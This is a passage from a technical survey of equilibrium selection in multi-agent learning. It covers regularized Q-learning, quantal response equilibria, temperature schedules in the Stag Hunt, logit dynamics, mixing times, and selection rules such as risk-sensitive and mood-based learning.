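This is the variance of g summed over agents. It is never negative, and it is zero only if each agent's actions all have the same regularized value. Then ln π(a) equals u(a)/τ plus a constant, which is the logit response. The agents therefore keep climbing until they reach a QRE.

Smooth learning dynamics climb the modified potential to whichever peak lies uphill from the agents' starting point. In the Stag Hunt at τ = 0.2, the modified potential is about 1.00 at the QRE near stag, 1.50 at the one near hare, and 0.87 at the QRE between them, where each agent hunts stag 65% of the time. Agents near the stag QRE stay there because reaching the hare QRE would require the potential to fall from 1.00 to 0.87, and the learning rule never lowers it. The stag QRE has the lower potential of the two peaks but gives both agents a higher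 payoff.

A QRE can also be a saddle point rather than a maximum. In the choose-different game, the agents who settle at 50% are at a saddle point. They each earn 0.5, although at the same temperature they could earn 0.96 by specializing in different actions. Agents who start with identical policies get identical updates, so their policies stay identical. If their policies differ even slightly, the difference grows and they leave the saddle point.

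The original potential curves upward in some directions, because agents gain by changing together, while the entropy terms curve downward everywhere. When τ is high enough, the downward curvature outweighs the upward curvature, and the regularized potential has only one peak. In the Stag Hunt, this is guaranteed by the time τ reaches 0.625, the same temperature above which the logit response is a contraction.

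*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games in which agents choose numbers from an interval, such as how much electricity to use. With even a small regularizer, the potential in these games is strictly concave, and its unique maximum is the only regularized equilibrium. The regularizer therefore selects the equilibrium with the highest potential. Games with finitely many actions and several strict equilibria have more than one regularized equilibrium at low temperatures.

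### Convergence in potential games

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learning converges from any starting point to a connected set of QRE in weighted potential games, where each agent's gain from a change of action is a fixed multiple of the change in potential. Agents may have different temperatures and learning speeds, as long as these stay constant. The proof relies only on the modified potential rising and being unable to rise forever, so it doesn't show which QRE the agents will reach.

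They also bound each agent's regret in every game, including those without a potential. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned from the best fixed policy in hindsight, here counting the entropy bonus. From a uniform start, total regret never exceeds a bound that is constant over time and grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. But low regret does little to distinguish equilibria. For example, an agent whose partner always hunts hare has no regret if it hunts hare too.

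Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, replace continuous time with ordinary discrete rounds in which all agents update at once. Each agent needs to know only its own expected payoff from each action. With payoffs between 0 and 1, N agents and a potential between 0 and Φmax, they require

η ≤ 1 / (2(min(√N, 2Φmax) + τ)).

Under this limit, the modified potential never decreases between rounds. For two agents with a shared payoff at τ = 0.25, the largest permitted η is 0.30, far below the η = 4 that would make the update a full logit response. The limit therefore rules out the alternation described above.

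The equilibrium gap is the most any agent could gain by deviating, counting the entropy bonus. If agents start from uniform policies, the average gap over the run falls below ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/(τ²ε²), regardless of how many actions each agent has. Setting τ = ε/(2 ln n), where n is the number of actions, gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game in roughly 1/ε⁴ rounds, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 16.

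Cen and colleagues ran an experiment with four agents, 20 actions each and randomly drawn potentials. As expected, the agents approached a QRE faster at τ = 0.01 than at τ = 0.001, but their exploitability in the original game stopped improving, while at τ = 0.001 it fell much lower. These results don't show which equilibrium the agents approached.

Agents that start with uniform policies cannot end with a lower average potential than random play gives, because uniform policies have the highest possible entropy and the modified potential never falls. For a team, this means the final reward is at least what the team would earn by acting at random. In the choose-different game, the two rewards are equal because uniform play is already a QRE, so agents that start there never move.

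These results assume exact expected payoffs. In *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games*, Donmez and Sayin (2024) study agents that see only some of the other agents' actions and otherwise learn from the payoffs they receive. They prove convergence to QRE in networks of two-player games if the whole game is zero-sum or has a potential. This extends the guarantee to more realistic information but, like the earlier results, does not single out an equilibrium.

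### Convergence without a potential

When a game is not a potential game, agents may never settle. In *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, Cianfanelli and Como (2023) study a large population playing a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each action also earns 2 against itself. They use a closely related rule in which the population moves straight toward the logit response. At τ = 0.2, play converges to one of three nearly pure equilibria, depending on the start. At τ = 0.5, they find a cycle that attracts nearby play. At τ = 1, the population converges to uniform play.

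Enough entropy removes such cycles in any finite game. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the shared update to games with arbitrary payoffs between 0 and 1. If τ is more than twice the total number of actions across all agents, and the step size is small enough, the gap to a QRE shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Since this holds from any starting point, the theorem identifies a single equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán attributes the stabilizing effect of entropy on multi-agent training to this uniqueness rather than to better exploration.

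That equilibrium is close to random play. With two agents and two actions each, the condition requires τ above 8, and at that temperature each action's probability stays between 0.47 and 0.53, whatever the payoff difference. When the Stag Hunt's payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this threshold corresponds to τ = 24 in the original units, where each agent hunts stag 49.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement keeps the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments with random three-agent games, learning failed to converge with little or no regularization, converged unevenly at intermediate temperatures, and converged steadily at high ones.

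*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives milder conditions for agents that interact only with their neighbors on a network. Q-learning reaches a unique QRE if each agent's temperature exceeds its number of neighbors times the largest change in the payoff of any of its actions that one neighbor can cause by switching actions. In the Stag Hunt this change is 3, because the payoff of stag is either 3 or 0. If agents in a ring play the Stag Hunt with both neighbors, a temperature above 6 is sufficient for a ring of any size. If 100 agents all play one another, the threshold rises to 297. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: for a single pair the threshold is 3, but the Stag Hunt has only one QRE at any temperature above 0.363.

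Hussain and colleagues then lower the temperature from that safe level. They show that the most an agent could gain by deviating from a QRE, measured without the entropy bonus, equals its temperature times the sum of its entropy and the logarithm of its largest action probability. A central coordinator finds the agent with the largest such gain, lowers that agent's temperature, and runs learning until it converges again. The coordinator stops when learning no longer converges and keeps the last QRE it found. This brings play closer to a Nash equilibrium, and the result should depend little on the initial policies because the procedure starts where only one QRE exists. The procedure is not guaranteed to bring the agents to the equilibrium that gives them the highest rewards.

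Other work allows regularizers besides entropy. Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for agents whose payoffs include any of a broad class of smooth penalties, and show that it exists under mild conditions. *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) develops a learning method for agents that each have their own penalty and estimate payoffs from noisy repeated play. Its finite-time guarantees of convergence rest on assumptions under which the game has a single regularized equilibrium, so they do not apply to games with several.

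A unique QRE does not by itself establish that learning from sampled payoffs converges. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives conditions under which exact logit responses converge to a unique QRE from any starting point, but notes that learning from random samples generally needs a separate proof. Zero-sum games are more favorable to convergence. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that smooth Q-learning always converges to a unique QRE in a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games.

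### Heating and cooling the Stag Hunt

The theorems for potential games assume a fixed temperature, but designers often change it during training. Suppose two hunters start at the stag QRE with τ = 0.2, and their shared temperature rises slowly to 1 and then falls again. The table gives the probability of hunting stag at the QRE they occupy.

| Temperature τ | While heating | While cooling |
|---|---|---|
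| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.0006 |
| 0.3 | 0.948 | 0.007 |
| 0.35 | 0.883 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

As τ rises, the hunters at first become slightly less likely to hunt stag. Meanwhile, the unstable QRE that marks the edge of the stag region moves toward their stable QRE, from a stag probability of 0.65 at τ = 0.2 to 0.77 at τ = 0.35. At τ of about 0.363, the stable and unstable QRE meet at 0.82 and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

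With the stag peak gone, the modified potential slopes upward all the way to the hare QRE, and the hunters go from hunting stag 82% of the time to about 2%. Further heating makes them more random, so the probability of hunting stag rises to 35% at τ = 1. When the temperature falls again, they follow the hare QRE down. The stag QRE reappears at τ = 0.363, but by then they are far from it. Each hunter's payoff starts close to 3 and ends at 1.5.

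Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. At τ = 0.3 the hunters hunt stag 95% of the time when the temperature is rising and less than 1% of the time when it is falling, with the same payoffs and learning rule. The final temperature of a training run is therefore not enough to predict its outcome.

The temperature also has to stay high for long enough. Just above the bifurcation, the potential is nearly flat where the stag QRE used to be, so learning is slow there. Hunters who start at a stag probability of 0.883 take about 21 units of time in the learning equation to fall below 0.6 at τ = 0.4, but only about 2 at τ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, that is roughly 210 updates versus 22. If the temperature returns to zero before they fall below 0.6, they go back to stag.

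### When one hot agent is enough

If the agents have different temperatures, the QRE form a surface over the plane of temperature pairs. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the shape of this surface depends on each agent's probability of choosing the first action in the mixed Nash equilibrium. If both probabilities are above one half, the surface has two disconnected pieces.

In the Stag Hunt both probabilities are 0.6. At a QRE, an agent hunts stag more than half the time only if stag has the higher expected payoff, which requires its partner to hunt stag more than 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the partner, so the first agent must also be above 60%. Every QRE therefore has both agents above 0.6 or both below 0.5, whatever their temperatures. No gradual path along the surface connects stag to hare, so agents can move between them only by jumping at an edge of the surface.

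Only the piece containing hare extends to infinite temperature. One agent can therefore move both from stag to hare by raising its own temperature. If the second agent's temperature is close to zero, it hunts stag as long as the first does so more than 60% of the time. The first agent drops below 60% when its temperature exceeds about 2.47. The second agent then switches to hare, and both keep hunting hare after the first agent cools.

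The surface is connected when, in the mixed equilibrium, one agent chooses the first action more than half the time and the other chooses it less than half the time. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, both agents want to coordinate, but the row agent earns more at the first equilibrium (1.5 versus 1) and the column agent earns more at the second (2 versus 1). Both earn 0 if they mismatch. In the mixed equilibrium, the row agent chooses the first action two thirds of the time and the column agent chooses it 40% of the time.

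Against a partner who acts at random, each agent now prefers a different action. If both temperatures are high, the agent that cools first therefore determines which equilibrium they reach, as in the earlier game with unequal temperatures. A temporary rise in temperature can thus move the agents to a different equilibrium or return them to the one where they began, depending on how their temperature schedules overlap.

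### Experiments with two schedules

Leonardos and Piliouras simulate these games with two kinds of temperature schedule. Under explore-then-exploit, the temperature starts high and falls linearly to zero. Under a one-cycle schedule, it starts low, rises to a peak near the middle of the run and falls to zero. They test every combination of the two schedules across the two agents, with 20,000 policy updates per run.

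In the Pareto Coordination game, the agents receive 1 each at the first equilibrium, 1.5 and 1.8 at the second, and 0 if their actions don't match. The second equilibrium is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. Agents ended there regardless of where they started, so raising the temperature moved those that began at the worse equilibrium to the better one. In the Stag Hunt, the same schedules always led to the hare equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, the outcome changed when the second agent switched from one schedule to the other while the first kept its one-cycle schedule.

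Other experiments used games with ten actions per agent. In one, the potential's values were drawn at random between 0 and 10, and the best outcome was set to 10. The 100 runs each started near a different pair of actions and used one-cycle temperature schedules. Before the temperature rose, the runs sat at different local peaks. At the highest temperature they all converged to nearly uniform play, and after cooling they all reached the global maximum.

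When the second agent explored less in the same game, all 100 runs again ended at a single outcome, but this time its potential was 9.561, below the global maximum. Even the runs that started next to the global maximum ended at this outcome.

In a ten-action game that rewards players only for choosing the same action, every run with strong exploration reached the best action. With weaker exploration, the average potential ended at 8.559 out of a possible 10. By Zhang's condition from the previous section, the principal branch ends at the best action in games like this one, so the shortfall probably comes from the temperature schedule rather than the payoffs.

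These simulations fit the geometric account closely, but they cover a handful of games and use expected payoffs instead of random samples. Leonardos and Piliouras leave out games without a potential because those results depended on how they divided continuous time into steps.

### Unbounded gain and unbounded loss

Heat can help or hurt by any factor. Leonardos and Piliouras prove this with two families of games that resemble the Stag Hunt. For any number M, the first family has these payoffs to the row agent, and the column agent's mirror them:

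| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2M | 0 |
| Second | 2M − 1 | 2 |

An agent loses 1 by leaving the first equilibrium and 2 by leaving the second, so the second is risk-dominant however large M is. If both agents initially choose the first action more than two thirds of the time and keep their temperatures low, they stay at the first equilibrium and earn 2M each. If either agent raises its temperature enough and then lowers it, they end at the second equilibrium and earn 2 each. With M = 100, exploration reduces each agent's payoff from 200 to 2.

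To get the opposite result, they change the 0 to 1.5. An agent that deviates from the second equilibrium now loses only 0.5, so the first becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. If both agents start by choosing the first action less than a third of the time, they stay at the second equilibrium at zero temperature and earn 2. Raising the temperature enough moves them to the first, where they earn 2M.

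The factor has no limit because learning responds only to differences between an agent's own actions. Raising M adds the same amount to both actions whenever the partner chooses the first, so it changes the agents' welfare without changing their incentives. The starting points in each family make up a ninth of all possible policy pairs for every M, so the theorem does not depend on a rare start. It shows only how large the effect can be, not its usual size. For a given two-action game with a disconnected surface, however, the direction of the effect is predictable because heating leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is an improvement exactly when that equilibrium gives a higher payoff than the one the agents left.

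### When the starting point survives

Cianfanelli and Como show that in every population game, each strict Nash equilibrium (one where every agent would lose by deviating) has a stable QRE near it at low enough temperatures, so learning that starts nearby stays nearby. They also show that at high enough temperatures, a single QRE attracts play from every starting point. A game with several strict equilibria must therefore lose stable QRE as the temperature rises.

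At low temperature, learning stays near the equilibrium where it starts because the logit response is almost flat near a strict equilibrium. At the stag QRE at τ = 0.2, if the partner's stag probability falls by one percentage point, the agent's logit response falls by only about 0.09 points, and the disturbance dies out. At the unstable QRE between stag and hare, the same change would move the response by about 2.8 points, and the disturbance would grow. This comparison does not depend on an equilibrium's payoff, and the same mechanism protects hare more strongly than stag.

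The temperature needed to make the outcome independent of the starting point depends on the game. In simulations of Q-learning in large random games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) finds a critical temperature above which learning reaches the same point from any start. Below it, games with positively correlated payoffs have several possible endpoints. The critical temperature rises with the number of players and with the correlation between their payoffs.

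Below that level, small details of the starting conditions can matter. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) examines slow learning in a repeated game with two equilibria, one in which both agents always defect and one in which both cooperate until someone defects. If the agents start with different strategies from these two, each agent's best reply is to switch to the other's strategy. Their initial estimates of the actions' values determine which agent switches first, and therefore the outcome.

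The three-action team game from the previous section, in which matching on the first, second or third action gives a reward of 6, 5 or 4, can end in any of these ways. Agents that start near the first action at a low temperature stay there and earn 6. Agents that start from uniform policies with no entropy term converge to the third action, which does best with a random partner, and earn 4. Agents that start at a high temperature and lower it slowly follow the principal branch to the second action and earn 5. Annealing improves on unregularized learning from uniform policies, but it would lower the reward of a team that had already found the best outcome.

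## Logit dynamics: where noisy play spends its time in the long run

Smooth learners stop at whichever peak of the modified potential lies uphill from their starting point. Agents that respond noisily to each other's latest actions never stop, because a few unlikely choices will eventually carry them from any equilibrium to any other. Equilibrium selection then means how much of their time they spend at each equilibrium. In potential games a simple formula gives these fractions, and at low temperatures agents spend almost all their time at the joint action with the highest potential, which in the Stag Hunt is hare-hare. But the time needed to get there grows exponentially as the temperature falls, so a training run may end long before the formula applies.

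### A random walk over joint actions

The economist Lawrence Blume introduced the standard model in 1993. At every step, one agent chosen at random draws a new action from its logit response to the others' current actions, and the other agents repeat their previous actions. Engineers usually call this rule log-linear learning, and computer scientists call it logit dynamics.

The agents store no probabilities, so what happens next depends only on the current joint action. The Stag Hunt has four joint actions. Suppose both hunters are hunting stag at τ = 0.25. Whichever hunter revises can get 3 from stag or 2 from hare, and switches to hare with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), or 1.8%. After such a switch, the next hunter to revise will almost certainly match the other, which restores stag-stag half the time and leads to hare-hare the other half. To leave hare-hare, a hunter must give up a payoff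 of 1.5 instead of 1, which happens in 0.25% of revisions.

### The Gibbs distribution

Let a and a′ be joint actions that differ only in agent i's action. With n agents, the probability of moving from a to a′ in one step is

P(a → a′) = (1/n) · exp(uᵢ(a′)/τ) / Σ exp(uᵢ(b)/τ),

where the sum covers the joint actions b that agent i can reach by changing its own action. The move back has the same denominator, because the other agents' actions are the same in both cases. Dividing one probability by the other gives

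P(a → a′) / P(a′ → a) = exp((uᵢ(a′) − uᵢ(a))/τ) = exp((Φ(a′) − Φ(a))/τ).

The second equality holds because agent i's gain equals the change in the potential Φ. Now suppose that play is at each joint action for a share of the time

μ(a) = exp(Φ(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Φ(b)/τ), with the sum over all joint actions b.

Moves from a to a′ are then as frequent as moves from a′ to a. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the shares constant. These shares form the Gibbs distribution. Because the agents can get from any joint action to any other, the long-run shares are the same wherever play starts.

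In the long run, play spends exp(−d/τ) times as much time at a joint action whose potential is d below the maximum as it does at a maximizer. This ratio goes to zero as τ does, so the potential maximizers are the only stochastically stable states, as Jaleel and Shamma (2018) explain in *Path to Stochastic Stability*.

In the Stag Hunt, the potential is 1 at stag-stag, 1.5 at hare-hare and 0 at the two mismatches. The table gives the share of time play spends at each outcome. The last two columns give the expected number of revisions before hunters who start at one equilibrium first reach the other.

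| Temperature τ | Stag-stag | Hare-hare | Mismatched | Revisions from stag to hare | Revisions from hare to stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 48.7% | 21.7% | 9 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.4% | 112 | 817 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.001% | 44,000 | 6.5 million |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 99.995% | under 0.001% | 970 million | 21 trillion |

At low temperatures, leaving an equilibrium takes about 2 exp(d/τ) revisions, where d is the drop in potential that the first deviating hunter causes. The drop is 1 from stag and 1.5 from hare. The factor of 2 arises because half of all deviations end with a return to the old equilibrium.

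### Metastability

At τ = 0.1, the Gibbs distribution gives stag-stag less than 1% of the time. But two hunters who start there have about an 80% chance of never reaching hare-hare in 10,000 revisions. An observer would conclude that they had learned to hunt stag. The problem remains when the hunters start from random actions. A mismatched pair is equally likely to move to stag-stag or hare-hare, so half of these runs settle on stag-stag first. About 40% of all random starts would settle there and not reach hare-hare within 10,000 revisions.

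Physicists call a state metastable if a system stays in it for a long time before moving to a more durable one. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) defined this idea precisely for games in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*. A metastable distribution describes play accurately for a very long time, but not forever. If the hunters start at stag-stag, this distribution puts almost all its probability on stag-stag and a little on the mismatches.

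Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, ask when metastable distributions exist as the number of agents grows. Some potential games have none. But if the shape of the potential stays essentially the same as agents are added, every starting point has a metastable distribution that lasts longer than any polynomial in the number of agents. Play reaches it in polynomial time if the temperature is not too low compared with the largest change in potential one agent can cause. They prove this by dividing the joint actions into regions that are easy to explore but hard to leave, and regions that play leaves quickly. A run of realistic length should therefore follow the Gibbs distribution restricted to the region where it gets stuck, which depends on where it starts.

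### How long the long run is

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of play is close to the Gibbs distribution from every start. The usual standard is that no event's probability differs by more than a quarter. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove that in a potential game with n agents and at most m actions each, the mixing time is at most

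2mn · exp(ΔΦ/τ) · (ln 4 + ΔΦ/τ + n ln m),

where ΔΦ is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. For the Stag Hunt at τ = 0.1 this gives 465 million revisions. The true figure is about 60,000, because the slowest start is stag-stag and leaving it requires a drop of only 1. But the exponential term is unavoidable in general. Auletta and colleagues construct games in which two large regions of high potential are separated by a ring of low potential, and there the mixing time does grow roughly as exp(ΔΦ/τ).

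Mixing is fast at high temperatures. If τ exceeds n times the largest change in potential that one agent can cause, the mixing time grows only as n ln n. For the Stag Hunt, this condition is τ above 3. At τ = 3, play is at hare-hare 33% of the time and at stag-stag 28%. The long-run prediction is therefore nearly uninformative at temperatures high enough to meet the condition. Games in which every agent has a dominant strategy avoid this trade-off because their mixing time has a bound that does not depend on temperature, although the bound can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

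When many agents play only with their neighbors, the shape of the network matters. Suppose each agent's payoff is its average from playing the Stag Hunt with every neighbor, and everyone starts at stag. In a ring, one agent's switch to hare lowers the potential by 1. Each of its neighbors then does better with hare, so hare can spread around the ring without lowering the potential further. If 100 agents all play one another, about 40 have to switch against their interest before the rest do better with hare, and the potential falls by about 20. At τ = 0.1, the corresponding exponential factor is exp(10) for the ring and exp(203) for the fully connected group. Auletta and colleagues' general bound for coordination games on networks is exponential in the network's cutwidth, which is the largest number of links crossing any one gap when the agents are lined up in the order that makes this number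 smallest.

Designers may care more about reaching a high potential than about the full distribution. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the first upper bound on the time this takes that holds in every potential game. With payoffs and potential between 0 and 1, the expected potential comes within ε of its maximum after a number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of agents. For ten agents with four actions each, a single best joint action, a gap of 0.1 to the next-best potential, and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10^300 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and many games will be far quicker. Finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete, so no rule can be fast in every potential game unless every NP problem has an efficient algorithm. If the agents are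 interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, the bound becomes polynomial in the number of agents.

Two rules with the same long-run distribution can also differ in how they reach it. Jaleel and Shamma compare log-linear learning with a rule based on the Metropolis algorithm. Under the Metropolis rule, the revising agent draws one alternative action at random, switches if its payoff is at least as high, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−loss/τ). This rule satisfies detailed balance with the same Gibbs distribution, but the agent needs to know the payoff of only one alternative. Jaleel and Shamma prove that the barriers around any group of joint actions that traps both rules are no higher under the Metropolis rule. Under that rule, an agent playing a poor action switches to an equally poor one whenever it is drawn, while under log-linear learning the agent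 almost always chooses the best available action. Knowing the payoffs of all the alternatives can therefore slow the search for the potential maximizer.

In large networks, too, learning can fail to reach the equilibrium that long-run analysis predicts. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, studies agents who each choose whether to join a collective action that benefits them only if enough of their neighbors join. Using approximations from statistical physics and simulations on random networks, the paper finds that full coordination is stochastically stable over a wide range of conditions. But best-response play and reinforcement learning often get stuck before reaching it, because the number of inefficient equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents.

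### When agents revise at the same time

The derivation of the Gibbs distribution assumes that only one agent revises at a time, but most training programs update all agents at once. If both hunters revise at every step at τ = 0.25, each still hunts stag 12% of the time, but their choices become independent. They choose different actions 21% of the time instead of 0.4%, and each hunter's average payoff falls from 1.68 to 1.42. As τ goes to zero, the hunters still spend almost all their time at hare-hare.

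In other potential games, simultaneous revision changes the stochastically stable states themselves. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer developed a general method for finding these states. For each transition, they calculate the total payoff that the revising agents sacrifice compared with their best replies. They then add up these sacrifices over sets of transitions that lead to a given state from all other states, and find the smallest total for that state. A state is stochastically stable if no other state has a smaller total. When one agent revises at a time in a potential game, the stochastically stable states are the potential maximizers.

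Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, applies the method to agents who each place a job on one of several machines and prefer a lightly loaded machine. With three equal jobs and two machines, if agents revise one at a time, play settles on putting two jobs on one machine and one on the other. The outcome changes if any group of agents can revise together. The two agents who share a machine would each face a load of 2 whether they stayed or moved alone, so moving is a best reply. If both move, all three jobs end up on one machine. Every agent then prefers the empty machine, and all three may move there together. None of these steps requires a mistake, so they remain common as the noise vanishes. Every allocation is therefore stochastically stable, including the worst ones, which put all three jobs on the same machine.

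Penna shows that with m machines, the heaviest load in a stochastically stable state can approach m times the optimum, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it is always less than twice the optimum. Simultaneous revision is less harmful when agents benefit from making the same choice. Penna proves that agents who share the cost of a link between two points still select the cheapest link if no other link is equally cheap.

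Having all players update at once does not reliably shorten the mixing time either. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) finds that, as with one-at-a-time updates, the mixing time grows exponentially as the temperature falls in some games, while in others it has an upper bound that does not depend on temperature.

### Games without an exact potential

Most games have no potential, but some are close to a game that has one. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure the distance between two games by δ, the largest difference between them in what an agent gains by changing its own action. If a game with h joint actions is within δ of a potential game, its stochastically stable states have a potential, in that potential game, within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum. For a game near the Stag Hunt, h is 4, so the result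 guarantees that hare is selected as long as δ is below about 0.042. With ten agents and two actions each, h is 1,024, and the bound is informative only if the gap in potential between the maximum and the other states is thousands of times larger than δ.

In games without a potential, the walk can also select a different equilibrium than the principal branch of quantal response equilibria (QRE) does. In the earlier game where agents earn 14 and 7 for matching on the first action and 26 and 3 for matching on the second, the branch ends at the second equilibrium, but log-linear learning selects the first. The smallest loss from a mistake that can start an exit is the column agent's in both equilibria. It loses 7 at the first and 3 at the second. At τ = 1, leaving the first takes about 4,400 revisions and leaving the second about 84, so play is at the first about 98% of the time. The row agent's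 large payoff from the second action steers the branch but hardly affects the walk, because the column agent makes the mistakes that start exits.

### High potential and high welfare

Maddux and colleagues call the potential maximizer the efficient equilibrium, but the name fits only if welfare rises with the potential. In the Stag Hunt, the two are highest at different equilibria. A designer who controls the rewards can remove this conflict by giving all agents the same reward. In problems where agents spread out to cover an area, designers often instead set each agent's reward to its marginal contribution, the amount by which total coverage would fall without it. The potential then equals total coverage.

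A shared reward has a stronger effect on log-linear learning than on the principal branch. In the three-action team game where matching gives a reward of 6, 5 or 4, the branch ends at the action with reward 5. At low temperatures, log-linear learning spends almost all its time at the action with reward 6, however mismatches are rewarded. But agents that start at the action with reward 5 must let the team's reward fall to 2 before they can reach the better action. At τ = 0.1, this takes on the order of exp(30), or ten trillion, revisions.

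### Changing what noisy play selects

One way to favor stag is to change how agents value uncertain payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study a population whose members are matched at random. In place of the expected payoff E[R], a revising agent uses

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)].

A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative β gives extra weight to low ones. (This β is separate from the temperature.) The payoff for stag is 3 or 0 depending on the partner, while the payoff for hare is 2 or 1.5, so risk-seeking raises the value of stag more. At β = 0.35, the adjusted values against a partner who picks at random are 1.88 for stag and 1.76 for hare, so the agent prefers stag instead of the usual hare.

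Mohammadi and colleagues study two-action games where the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the better worst case. They prove that each such game has a single critical β. In a large enough population, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable above this value and the maximin equilibrium is stochastically stable below it. For the Stag Hunt payoffs used here, the critical value is about 0.35 with logit choice and about 0.23 if agents make all mistakes with equal probability, regardless of how much payoff they lose. The right setting of β therefore depends on the payoffs and the kind of noise. The effect also depends on random matching. In the two-hunter walk, each agent knows what its partner is doing and faces a certain payoff from each action, so its attitude to risk has no effect.

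Marden, Young and Pao replace the logit rule with one that gives each agent a mood, content or discontent, and a small error rate ε. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule for payoffs between 0 and 1. A discontent agent picks an action at random. A content agent usually repeats its action but tries another with a very small probability, ε raised to a power at least as large as the number of agents. Content agents remain content if the joint action stays the same. If the joint action changes, or if an agent was already discontent, the agent is content next with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its payoff.

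Agents settle on a joint action only if they all become content there at once. With n agents, this has probability ε raised to the power of n minus the total payoff, so it is most likely where the total is highest. Leaving takes one rare experiment, whatever the payoffs. If the Stag Hunt payoffs are divided by 3 to fit the range, discontent hunters who arrive at stag-stag always settle there, while at ε = 0.01 those who arrive at hare-hare settle only 1% of the time. The stochastically stable joint actions are the ones with the highest total payoff, provided that every group of agents can affect the payoff of someone outside it. These joint actions need not be Nash equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation has the highest total, this rule selects cooperation. Another rule that Zhang and colleagues discuss selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total.

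### From one-shot games to Markov games

The rules so far apply to a one-move game played repeatedly. In a Markov game, actions also affect the state, which is the situation the agents face next. Zhang and colleagues extend the rules to Markov games with a fixed number of stages. In their algorithm, a critic estimates the total future payoff of every joint action in every state. An actor then runs a rule such as log-linear learning separately in each state, using these estimates as the payoffs.

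The estimates keep changing while the actor learns, so results for fixed payoffs do not apply directly. The proof starts at the last stage, where the payoffs are fixed because no stage follows, and those results do apply. Average play there converges, which makes the estimates for the previous stage converge too, and so on back to the first. Log-linear learning therefore selects the policy that maximizes the Markov game's potential, if the game has one, and Marden, Young and Pao's rule selects the policy with the highest total payoff.

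Zhang and colleagues tested both rules in a two-stage stag hunt in which each agent earns 3.75 if both hunt stag at both stages, and 1 if both hunt hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning, with its noise slowly reduced, concentrated on hare, while the other rule concentrated on stag. All runs started from uniform policies, so the difference between the rules is better evidence than the hare result alone. The method requires every agent to observe the others' actions and keep an estimate for each joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time.

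In Wang and Wu's *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), agents play entropy-regularized best responses, but selection comes from how they revise their beliefs. Each agent plays the best response to its belief about the others' policies for a long period. It then sometimes tests the belief against what it observed and draws a new one if the test fails. Even if the belief passes, the agent may draw a new one, and is less likely to do so the higher its own expected payoff. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt current play. If all agents use the same exploration function, then as errors and exploration vanish, play concentrates on approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff among the agents. This criterion would favor stag, where the lowest payoff is 3, over hare, where it is 1.5.

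High payoffs for the learners can be bad for others. Wang and Wu apply the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms have enough patience, memory and information about their rivals, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more profit than the competitive one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are also identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. Such agents could collude without their designers programming them to.

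### From noisy actions to trained policies

A log-linear agent stores an action and reacts to its partner's latest one, whereas an agent trained by policy gradients stores probabilities and, over many small updates, reacts to its partner's average behavior. The two can behave quite differently at the same temperature. At the Stag Hunt's QRE for τ = 1, the hunters randomize independently, mismatch 45% of the time and earn 1.45 each. In the log-linear random walk, they mismatch 22% of the time and earn 1.83 each, because each responds to the other's latest action.

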